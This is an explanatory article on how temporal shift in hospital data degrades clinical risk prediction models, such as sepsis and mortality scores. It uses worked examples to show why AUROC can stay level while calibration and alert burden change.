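# Temporal Shift in Clinical Risk Prediction: Why Standard Performance Metrics Can Miss a Model's Decline

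## Clinical risk models and what it means for their data to shift

A clinical risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates each patient's probability of a defined event within a defined period, such as sepsis in the next day or death in the next 90 days. Hospitals use these models to decide which patients to watch closely, test or treat early. Developers fit a model to past records with known outcomes, and hospitals then run it on new patients, often for years. Over that time, patients, treatments, laboratory equipment, record software and how staff enter diagnoses all change.

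Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it now receives. Temporal shift is the kind that occurs over time within one setting. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that every prediction model eventually goes out of date, though usually no one has specified when.

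### From patient record to alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Because early treatment saves lives, sepsis is a common target for risk models. Suppose a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever and a suspected urinary infection. A nurse enters her age, temperature, blood pressure and pulse, and an hour later the laboratory adds a white-cell count. Software pulls these entries from her electronic record and turns them into the model's inputs, known as features. The model combines them into one number, say 0.08, meaning an 8% risk of sepsis within 24 hours. New readings during the day raise the number to 0.14 by evening.

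The hospital has chosen a decision threshold, and the model triggers an alert when the predicted risk is at or above it. With a threshold of 0.10, the evening prediction puts a warning on a nurse's screen. The nurse calls a doctor, who either starts treatment or decides it is a false alarm.

Working systems differ in how often they score patients and how those scores are used. COMPOSER, the sepsis model in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, produces a score every hour from arrival and notifies a nurse when the score passes 0.75. Scores between 0.50 and 0.75 were often false alarms, so a large language model first checks whether sepsis is among the likelier diagnoses. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the US record-software company Epic, runs every 15 minutes on 66 features. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of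 a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, it outputs a score from 0 to 100 that ranks risk but is not a probability. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for first trials, after which each health system chooses its own.

The outcome enters the data last, and only when somebody records whether the woman had sepsis, often as a billing or diagnosis code at discharge. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, relied on such codes for sepsis at two German hospitals. The codes don't include the time of onset, so the researchers could not tell whether an alert came before or after the sepsis began.

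### Ranking, risk and action

People ask at least three different things when they ask whether a model like this is any good.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is AUROC, also called the c-statistic, which is the probability that a random patient with the event gets a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

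A model can also be judged on its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Among patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 8%, about eight in a hundred should go on to have sepsis. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a clinic that offers a biopsy to men whose risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates risk, the clinic will perform many unnecessary biopsies, no matter how well the model ranks the men by risk.

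Evaluating a model also means measuring how many patients trigger an alert at the chosen threshold, how many of those patients have the event, and how many events the model misses. A model can rank patients well and still perform poorly on these measures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. Version 2 of Epic's model reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but it produced many alerts, and only a low proportion were correct.

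Whether accurate ranking or accurate risk estimates matter more depends on how the model is used. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, points out that emergency room triage mainly needs a good ranking, because staff want to know whom to see first. A doctor assessing cardiovascular risk needs the predicted risk itself to be accurate.

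### Three kinds of shift

To be exact about what changes, let X stand for a patient's features and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of patients who arrive for care. P(Y|X) is the risk of the event for patients with a given record, which a risk model is meant to estimate. P(Y) is the prevalence of the event, and P(X|Y) describes the records of patients with the event and, separately, those of patients without it.

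Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a neighbouring hospital closes and many of its patients in their eighties come to this one instead. This is covariate shift if an 85-year-old with a given set of readings is as likely to develop sepsis as before. But P(Y|X) can easily change too. If the new patients are frailer in ways the model's features do not capture, their risk at the same readings is higher.

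Label shift, or prevalence shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give seasonal influenza as an example. Flu looks much the same in January as in October, but more patients have it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of patients with flu have both fever and cough, compared with 10% of patients without flu. In October, 5% of patients have flu. Out of 1,000 patients, 40 have flu with both symptoms and 95 have both symptoms without flu, so a patient with fever and cough has a 30% chance of flu. In January, 20% have flu, so the counts become 160 and 80 and the chance rises to 67%, but a model fitted in October would still predict 30%.

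Concept shift is a change in the relationship between features and outcome. A revised disease definition is the clearest example. Older definitions of sepsis relied largely on signs of inflammation, whereas the current one, Sepsis-3, requires organ dysfunction. The same patient, with an infection, a fever and a racing pulse but no organ dysfunction, could count as septic under an older definition but not under Sepsis-3. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that Epic trained version 2 of its sepsis model on Sepsis-3. A hospital that counts cases by another definition is therefore testing the model against an outcome it was not trained to predict.

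A change in P(Y|X) is not enough to identify concept shift, because label shift can also cause one, as the flu example shows. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) studies ways to estimate how common a class is in new data. It distinguishes the two shifts by P(X|Y), which stays the same under label shift but changes under concept shift. The table follows this scheme, in which concept shift does not change the mix of patients.

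| | P(X) | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | may change | changes | same |
| Label shift | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Concept shift | same | usually changes | changes | changes |

The terminology in this field is inconsistent. González and colleagues list seven other names for what they call prior probability shift, including "label shift."

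Hospitals seldom see one of the table's three pure types of shift alone, so the types are best treated as components of a change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million patients to predict hospital admission or death within 90 days. The share of patients with the outcome fell from 3.8% for the 2016 scores to 3.0% for the 2020 scores. Over the same years, 19 of the model's inputs shifted markedly, including office visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and several laboratory values. P(X) and P(Y) therefore both changed, and there is no particular reason to think that either conditional distribution stayed the same.

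### A shift in the data is not yet a decline

Performance drift is a change in a model's measured performance over time. Dataset shift may or may not cause it, and authors often fail to distinguish the two. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) defines dataset shift as a deterioration in performance that results from a change in patients, which excludes changes in patients that don't worsen performance.

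Dolin and colleagues distinguish a shift in the data from a decline in performance by using two statistical tests. The first tests whether the data come from the same distribution before and after deployment; its null hypothesis is that p₀ = p₁. The second tests whether a performance measure M has fallen by more than a tolerated amount τ; its null hypothesis is that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ. A hospital can reject the first null hypothesis without having grounds to reject the second. For example, if patients' postcodes change but the model gives postcodes almost no weight, the data have shifted but the predictions barely change.

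A change in a model's patients can increase its alerts without making it less accurate. Wong and colleagues found that as COVID-19 reached 24 US hospitals, the daily share of patients who triggered an alert from the first version of Epic's sepsis model rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained. But hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients, and a good model should produce more alerts for sicker patients. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their figures show a burden on staff but not whether the model had got worse.

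Data shift and performance decline can occur together without one explaining the other. Kolla and colleagues retrained the veterans' model without the inputs they had linked to the decline, and performance fell just as much. This result casts some doubt on their description of those inputs as significant contributors.

Measured performance can also drop when the data have not shifted. At a small hospital with ten sepsis cases a month, a model that catches 80% of cases on average will, by chance alone, catch six or fewer in about one month out of eight. Someone looking at the chart for such a month may well conclude that the model is failing.

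A hospital can also cause a shift itself by changing which patients it runs a model on. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center by its number needed to screen, meaning how many patients the model flags for each one who goes on to have suicidal thoughts or make an attempt. The monthly median was 19 in the first year but jumped to 136 from February 2021, after the medical center began running the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the median was 22, close to the first-year figure.

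### Testing a model on later years

Researchers usually cannot wait to see how time affects a model, so they use old records. In temporal validation, they train a model on data from earlier years, then test it, unchanged, on patients from later years at the same place. Splitting all the records at random would not show the effect of time, because the training and test sets would both include every year.

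In one such test, reported in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019, with a threshold of 10%. Of every 100 later patients, about 11 had sepsis. Compared with its performance in the earlier years, the model missed one more of those 11 and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

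Davis and colleagues warn that a model in live use may receive its inputs through different software links and at different times than the research database suggests, so a model can pass a temporal validation on past data and still perform poorly as soon as it goes live.

Any claim that a model has declined also needs a reference period, an earlier period against which later data and performance are compared. The choice of period can change the size of the decline. In the veterans' study, 14.3% of the patients flagged as high-risk in 2020 went on to have the outcome, which was 4.0 percentage points lower than in 2016 and 1.4 points lower than in 2019.

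Outcome delay, the time between a prediction and when its outcome is known and recorded, also complicates the 2019 figure. Kolla and colleagues took each year's scores from December and the 90-day outcomes from the following March. The outcomes for the December 2019 scores therefore came from March 2020, as the pandemic arrived, and the outcome rate had already dropped to 3.1%, from 3.9% a year earlier. The outcomes for the 2019 reference year were therefore probably not pre-pandemic, even though the predictions were.

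The delay before outcomes are known differs greatly between models. A sepsis label may arrive at discharge, days or weeks after the alert, while a ten-year cardiovascular prediction takes ten years to check. Until then, a hospital can monitor the distribution of inputs, P(X), as well as the model's predictions and alerts, but it cannot tell whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), has changed.

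Even once outcomes are known, whether a model appears to have declined depends on the metric. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict at triage which emergency patients would be admitted to a hospital in Perth, Australia. They trained it on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. The data had clearly shifted, because a second model could tell later visits from earlier ones by their records alone with an AUROC of 0.701, where 0.5 would mean no detectable difference. The admission model's own AUROC averaged 0.875 over the six later years, slightly above the 0.860 of the reference period, but its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, almost quadrupled from 0.012 to 0.047.

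Both results can be true because the two scores depend on different parts of P(X,Y). Van Amsterdam explains that discrimination depends on P(X|Y) and calibration on P(Y|X). The alert rate, the share of patients who trigger an alert, depends only on P(X) once the model and threshold are fixed. When flu season arrives, a flu model can still rank patients exactly as well as before while predicting risks that are far too low. Anyone relying on a stable score therefore has to check which changes would affect it.

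## How changes in hospital records and care degrade predictions

A risk model turns recorded features x into a predicted risk f(x) using a formula that stays fixed until someone updates it. Changes outside the model can make f(x) wrong in two ways. The same patient may produce a different x because staff or software record things differently, or the same x may correspond to a different risk because patients or treatments have changed. Some changes of either kind only make the predicted percentages wrong, while others also make the model rank patients in the wrong order.

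### Patient mix

A new group of patients causes errors only if the model's formula is wrong for them. It often is, because developers fit a model mostly to the most common kinds of patients in their data. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, is one example. In a hospital with few dialysis patients, a very high creatinine usually means that someone has suddenly become very ill, so a model trained there will link it to a high risk of death. If the hospital then opens a dialysis unit, many of the new patients will have had high creatinine for years and be fairly stable, yet the model will rate them as higher risk than patients in more danger.

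*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* reports that when researchers transferred a model from community hospitals to academic ones, AUROC fell by 0.05 among patients aged 65 or older. Among younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how many of the flagged patients have the event, fell by 0.26. The researchers suspect that this was partly because community hospitals admitted more nursing home residents. The model was moved between places, but a hospital whose catchment area changes over time could have the same problem more gradually.

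### Treatment and baseline risk

Better treatment lowers the risk associated with a given set of readings. Suppose a model gives a patient with pneumonia a 20% risk of death and a patient with a heart attack 25%. If care improves for everyone and both risks halve, the model overestimates both but still ranks the two patients correctly. If only heart-attack treatment improves, the true risks become 20% and 12.5%, and the model ranks them in the wrong order, which will lower AUROC if it happens with enough pairs.

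Public hospitals in Hong Kong have used APACHE IV, a formula for predicting deaths in intensive care, since 2007. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (Zhao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula overestimated deaths from 2008 to 2018 and attributes this to advances in care. The formula's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was still 0.875 for patients from those years. Some of the overestimate may have been there from the start, because APACHE IV's developers built it on patients in US hospitals.

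Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, used English health records to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease in about 1.1 million patients over the five years after a starting date chosen at random for each patient. They trained seven models on patients with starting dates up to 2000, then tested them on patients from each year between 2000 and 2010. The models included three established formulas, refitted to the English data, and a deep-learning model that uses a patient's whole medical history. AUROC fell for all seven as the gap between training and test dates widened, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease.

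To find out why, the researchers compared each predictor's distribution in the training and test data. Only blood pressure and smoking status had changed much, so they concluded that the relationship between predictors and disease had probably changed, which is called concept shift. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on elimination, and comparing predictors one at a time would miss a change in how they combine, such as an increase in patients with both diabetes and high blood pressure.

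Heart failure incidence changed substantially over the period, unlike that of stroke or coronary disease, and the heart-failure models also had the worst calibration. Some of that change may come from how the researchers chose patients. They excluded everyone who left the records within five years without a diagnosis, which removed about two-thirds of the heart-failure cohort. A change in how many people moved away or died of something else could therefore look like a change in heart failure incidence.

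Li and colleagues also retrained the models every year. AUROC then stayed within 2% across the test years, but calibration barely improved. A likely reason is that outcomes were not known until five years after patients entered the study. A model built for use in 2005 could be trained only on patients who entered before 2000, so its estimate of the heart failure rate was already out of date.

### Test ordering

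Doctors order tests when something worries them, so the presence of a test in the record is a clue to the patient's condition, whatever the result. Models learn to use this clue. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites an analysis of about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which some models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models came close to the published results of models that used the full record.

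A model that relies on which tests doctors order works only as long as their ordering habits stay the same. Suppose a crude sepsis model uses only one feature, whether a doctor has ordered a lactate test, which helps show how severe an infection is. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis. Doctors order the test for 70 of them and for 90 of the other 900. Of the 160 tested patients, 44% have sepsis, so the model gives each of them a 44% risk. Its AUROC is 0.80.

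Now the hospital adds lactate to the standard set of blood tests for all emergency patients. Every patient has the test, so the model predicts a 44% risk for all of them, although their health has not changed and the true rate is still 10%. AUROC drops to 0.50 because the model can no longer distinguish between patients. A real model has many other features and would degrade much less, but the error would arise in the same way.

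*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* also covers shifts in two blood tests: BNP, which rises when the heart is under strain, and D-dimer, which doctors use to look for blood clots. Both shifts changed performance in several groups of patients, and AUROC fell by 0.12 for people with respiratory disease. The BNP shift lowered AUROC by 0.26 for people with diseases of the nervous system. One possible reason a heart test matters so much for these patients is that doctors seldom order it for them, so its presence in the record is more informative than usual.

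### Diagnostic codes

Hospitals and insurers record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). On October 1, 2015, the United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth, which changed how the same illnesses were recorded and increased the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. A model built on ICD-9 has no weights for ICD-10 codes, so someone has to translate between the two, and the translation is imprecise. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, note that 27% of diagnosis codes had convoluted mappings and 3% had none.

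Researchers used insurance claims from about 1.2 million people with coronary artery disease. They matched each patient who developed heart failure or had a stroke with a patient who did not but who had the same age, sex and number of visits. They trained a neural network on patients up to the end of 2013 and plotted its AUROC month by month. It declined slowly at first, then fell quickly between October and December 2015.

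It fell even though the researchers had already translated all the old codes into new ones and cut every code to its first three characters, which removes most of the fine distinctions that ICD-10 added. Yet among stroke or heart-failure patients, some codes, such as the one for chronic ischemic heart disease, roughly doubled in frequency or more after the switch. Everyone in the study already had coronary artery disease, so a real increase in the disease is very unlikely to explain this.

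Matching on age and sex stops the model from using them to tell the two groups apart, which makes this a fairly direct test of the codes. It also fixes the share of patients with the event at one half, so the study cannot measure calibration in ordinary use. The speed of the fall is a little puzzling, because a patient assessed in November 2015 had a history that doctors had recorded almost entirely in the old codes. Perhaps the network gives a lot of weight to the last few visits, or perhaps the new codes changed which patients counted as having heart failure or a stroke. Monthly AUROCs cannot distinguish between these explanations.

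Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, found a similar break within one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Using 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, they trained separate models on each year to predict death in the hospital and tested them on every year. The models generally did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the coding switch. Grouping the codes into a few dozen broad chapters did not remove the break. The death rate stayed stable throughout, so label shift cannot explain the break.

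These results call for some caution. The database disguises dates to protect patients, so the year of an admission may be off by one, although the researchers reached the same main conclusions using three-year groups. More importantly, almost all of the models' inputs were codes from the admission in question, which coders usually finalize after the patient has left. A model for bedside use would depend much less on such codes, so the switch might barely affect it.

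*External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* points out that a regulatory change can also make records of a drug or procedure appear or disappear from one day to the next. When a drug is no longer recorded, a model receives the same data as if no one were taking it.

### Record systems and data pipelines

Hospitals sometimes replace their record software. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* describes a way to use one such replacement to separate earlier patients from later ones when their real dates are hidden. An older version of the Boston database has scrambled dates but shows which of two record systems held each patient's data, and the hospital changed systems around 2008. Researchers could therefore train a model on patients from one system and test it on patients from the other. However, any drop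 in performance could come from the new software as easily as from the passage of time.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, separated the effects of changes in records from those of changes in care. Their model estimates every day each University of Michigan hospital patient's risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea and often spreads in hospitals. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017, using a research database that receives its data between a day and a week late. Live predictions need more recent data, so the team built a second feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

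The model then ran on this feed from July 2020 to June 2021. No clinician saw its scores, so they could not change patients' outcomes by prompting someone to act. Afterward, the team also extracted the same patients' data from the research database, which gave them three sets of results. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, so lower is better.

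| Patients | Source of data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The first two rows show the effect of a year passing, and the last two show the effect of the live feed. AUROC rose by 0.005 over the year and fell by 0.016 with the live feed, for a net loss of 0.011. That loss could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.033 to a loss of 0.056. By contrast, nearly all of the worsening in the Brier score came over the year.

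Ötles and colleagues describe the model's calibration as fair, which seems generous. Fewer than 1% of patients caught the infection, so predicting 0.7% for every patient would have given a Brier score of about 0.007. The researchers also used each patient's highest daily score, which raises the predictions. The scores were usable for ranking patients, but not as probabilities in either year.

By the year in question, the first full year of COVID-19, the hospital had opened new wards for COVID patients and other units had emptied. Between the two years, 116 of the model's 8,070 features changed significantly, many of them involving medications or a patient's location. Seven of the ten features that measure how many infected patients are nearby also changed significantly. The researchers think these changes made it easier to tell who would become infected, which would explain why AUROC did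 not worsen.

The live feed had more ordinary faults. Flags that mark a laboratory result as abnormal could arrive up to a day after the result. Doctors often cancelled or changed medication orders, so the live model used some orders that later appeared differently in the research database. The two feeds also processed the same location codes differently. When the team replaced the live medication histories with those from the research database, AUROC for the first half of the study rose from 0.769 to 0.787. As a partial remedy, they switched from medication orders to records of drugs that nurses had given, which change less.

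The model did not run on 10 of the 356 days. For 46 patients, the live score and the later one differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those patients had been in the hospital through many of the days without scores. Large errors in 46 of nearly 27,000 hospital stays barely change an average over all of them.

A data pipeline can also fail to record some outcomes. Davis and colleagues checked a model at Vanderbilt that predicts hospital readmission, and they note that their data may miss patients readmitted elsewhere. If a competing hospital opened nearby and admitted some of these patients, Vanderbilt would record fewer readmissions. The model would then seem to overestimate risk, even if just as many patients were readmitted overall.

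### How far the ranking falls

AUROC falls when a change makes the model rank enough patients in the wrong order. One of the clearest cases is the sepsis model in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, which also used records from the Boston hospital. On intensive-care patients from 2017 to 2019, a model trained on data from 2008–2010 had an AUROC 0.090 lower than one trained on data from the later years.

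In the later years, the older model missed five sepsis cases and raised 32 false alarms per 100 patients, one more missed case and seven more false alarms than in its own period. The model trained on the later years missed four cases and raised 23 false alarms. The same researchers also built models for three other events. Those for death and for needing a ventilator held up better than the sepsis model, but the researchers did not investigate why.

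Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, found that a model trained only on older records was substantially worse at predicting suicide attempts. They tested models on 2020 patients, using records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. A model trained on all data up to 2019 reached an AUROC of 0.888, while one trained on data up to 2015 reached 0.824. The coding switch happened between those dates. Because the researchers used ICD codes both as features and to identify suicide attempts, the switch could have affected both the model's inputs and the outcome it was predicting.

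But the newer model also had a larger training set, which may explain some of the gap. By the study's yearly counts, the group had about 299,000 eligible patients up to 2019 and 164,000 up to 2015. Xiong and colleagues also averaged the loss in AUROC over many pairs of years, as a percentage of the amount by which an up-to-date model's AUROC exceeds 0.5. Models trained on pooled data lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. A 12.1% loss would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.76.

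The Hong Kong study found much less decline. Zhao and colleagues used 107,653 intensive-care admissions from 15 public hospitals to train ten versions of a model that predicts death, one on each year of data from 2008 to 2017. They tested all ten on patients from 2018. The version trained on 2008 data scored 0.852, the one trained on 2017 data scored 0.878, and the best, trained on 2013 data, scored 0.881.

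| Study | Event | Test patients | Older training data | Newer training data | AUROC lost with older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* | Sepsis | 2017–2019 | 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 0.090 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Suicide attempt | 2020 | Up to 2015 | Up to 2019 | 0.064 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Death | 2018 | 2008 | 2017 | 0.027 |

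The model's inputs may partly explain why ten-year-old data did so little harm in Hong Kong. They were mostly measurements from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, and the most influential were age, level of consciousness and urine output. Doctors have measured these in much the same way for decades, whereas billing codes change with each revision of the code book. No one has tested this explanation directly, and the three studies also differ in what they predict.

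The Hong Kong researchers left out 33,251 admissions with missing values, nearly a quarter of the total, so their test would not detect a fault that left gaps in the data. They also did not report calibration for the ten versions. The 2008 version may rank patients in 2018 almost as well as a newer one and still predict too many deaths, as APACHE IV did.

Most of these results come from records that are at least five years old, and recent studies of models in clinical use seldom last long enough to show any decline in performance. For instance, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* used data collected right after each hospital began using the new version.

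*Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, a 2026 study of an online therapy service, used past data to test two models. One predicted whether patients would finish the therapy, and the other whether they would drop out early. Researchers developed both on earlier years and tested them unchanged on later ones. The completion model ranked patients about as well as before, which was only modestly well, but it predicted more completions than there were. The dropout model got worse at ranking, and its Brier score was no better than that of a forecast giving everyone the average dropout rate. AUROC alone would have shown the dropout model's decline but not the completion model's overprediction.

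## Why AUROC and other summary scores can stay level

The online therapy service's completion model kept its AUROC even though it overpredicted, because AUROC depends only on the order of a model's predictions, not on their size. Most other summary scores take size into account, but many also depend on how common the event is, so they can stay level, or even improve, while the predicted risks become less accurate.

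### Counting pairs

To calculate AUROC, pair every patient who had the event with every patient who did not. A pair is in the right order if the patient with the event had the higher predicted risk. AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, with a tie counting as half. Leaving ties aside, the formula is

AUROC = (1 / N₊N₋) Σᵢ Σⱼ I(pᵢ > pⱼ)

Here i runs over the N₊ patients with the event, j runs over the N₋ patients without it, p is the predicted risk, and I is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

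Suppose a model scores seven patients. The three who develop sepsis have predicted risks of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four who do not have predicted risks of 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who develops sepsis with each who does not gives 12 pairs. The patient at 0.8 ranks above all four patients without sepsis, and the patients at 0.6 and 0.4 each rank above three of them. Ten pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. The predicted risks also add up to 3, the number of sepsis cases.

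Suppose a software fault halves every prediction. The order stays the same, so AUROC is still 10/12, but the predictions add up to only 1.5 cases. At a decision threshold of 0.5, the model used to trigger three alerts, two of them correct. It now triggers none, because the highest prediction is 0.4.

The same holds for any strictly increasing change to the predictions. If pᵢ was above pⱼ before the change, it still is afterward, so every term in the sum stays the same. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is cancerous. Dividing all its predictions by 100 would steer even women at extremely high risk away from cancer surgery, but AUROC would not change.

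They also ran a simulation in which they knew every patient's true risk. They distorted the correct predictions in eight ways that preserved their order, and AUROC was 0.746 every time. The O:E ratio, which is the number of observed events divided by the sum of predicted risks, ranged from 0.40, where the model predicted two and a half times as many events as occurred, to 2.30, where it predicted fewer than half as many.

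In a real hospital, the predictions more often stay the same while the event rate changes. Under label shift, records within each outcome group look the same as before, so AUROC stays level even if every predicted risk is now too high.

### The spread of patient risk

AUROC can also change when nothing is wrong with the model. Patients are easier to rank when their risks differ widely, so AUROC tends to be lower among patients with similar risks.

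Suppose a model correctly gives each of a hospital's 1,000 patients a risk of 10%, 30% or 50%. In the first year, 400 patients are at 10%, 200 at 30% and 400 at 50%, and AUROC is 0.73. Then family doctors begin treating the mildest cases themselves, and ambulances start taking the sickest patients to a specialist center. The next 1,000 patients include only 100 at 10% and 100 at 50%, with 800 at 30%. The event rate is still 30% and every prediction is still correct, but AUROC drops to 0.59 because it compares patients who had the event with patients who didn't, and many more of those pairs now have the same predicted risk.

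A real decline can also go unnoticed for the same reason. Suppose another hospital starts with the narrow mix of patients and later gets the varied one. The model's features also become less informative, so patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually have a risk of 22.5%, and those with a predicted risk of 50% have a risk of 37.5%. AUROC is 0.59 both before and after, although the predictions are now off by 12.5 percentage points for 800 of the 1,000 patients. The model also still predicts the correct total number of events, 300.

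*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* found that a statistical test comparing AUROC between two groups of patients can be misleading. The test detected a difference when only the patient mix had changed, but found none when predictors had become weaker and patients more varied.

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, measured how much patient mix matters in practice by testing 104 published models on clinical trial data. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials. Trials have strict entry criteria, so their participants tend to be more alike than patients in ordinary care.

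To separate the effect of patient mix from errors in the models, the researchers calculated a model-based AUROC, which is the AUROC a model would reach in the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. Calculating it requires only the predictions, not the outcomes. The median was 0.68, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.68 reflects patient mix, and the further drop to 0.64 reflects errors in the models.

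Published accounts disagree about the size of each part. Patient mix accounts for about two-thirds of the drop by those medians, but Gulati and colleagues put its share at about half. The difference may arise partly because the 0.76 comes only from the 111 of 158 tests for which developers had reported an AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite the same three medians but put the share due to patient mix at about one third, which appears to be the share due to errors in the models. Patient mix explains nearly all of the drop for models of acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and related emergencies, because AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the model-based value was 0.71.

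In the invented hospitals, comparing the two values distinguishes the harmless change from the real decline:

| Situation | Patients at predicted risks of 10%, 30% and 50% | True risks | AUROC | Model-based AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied patients, correct model | 400, 200, 400 | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Similar patients, correct model | 100, 800, 100 | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
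| Varied patients, outdated model | 400, 200, 400 | 22.5%, 30%, 37.5% | 0.59 | 0.73 |

How strongly AUROC depends on spread is a matter of mathematics. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the relationship for a single predictor that follows a normal distribution. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses an approximate formula of this kind:

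AUROC ≈ Φ(σ/√2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of patients' risks on the log-odds scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A σ of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76. If patients become more alike and σ shrinks by a third, AUROC falls to 0.68 without any error in the model.

### When the event rate changes

Some researchers prefer other scores to AUROC when an event is rare, but most of these scores change with the event rate, which makes them hard to interpret over time. For example, the flu model fitted in October predicts a 30% risk for patients with both fever and cough and about 1% for everyone else. If it flags everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, it will flag 80% of patients with flu and 10% of patients without it in any month.

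Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the event, and recall is the share of patients with the event the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold, and analysts often approximate it with average precision.

Between October and January, the share of patients with flu rises from 5% to 20%, and the scores change as follows:

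| Score | October | January |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| AUPRC (average precision) | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.038 | 0.125 |

F1 and AUPRC improve greatly, even though the model is no better at telling flu from other illnesses and its predictions are now far too low. They improve only because flu is more common, so a flagged patient is more likely to have it. In spring, both scores will fall again, and someone who sees only the chart may think the model has failed.

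Accuracy barely changes, but this is little evidence that the model still works. In October, 95% of patients do not have flu, so a model that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 0.95, which is higher than the flu model's.

The Brier score does get worse in January, but about three-fifths of the increase would have occurred even with fully corrected January predictions, which would score 0.091. This is because outcomes are harder to predict when 20% of patients have flu than when 5% do.

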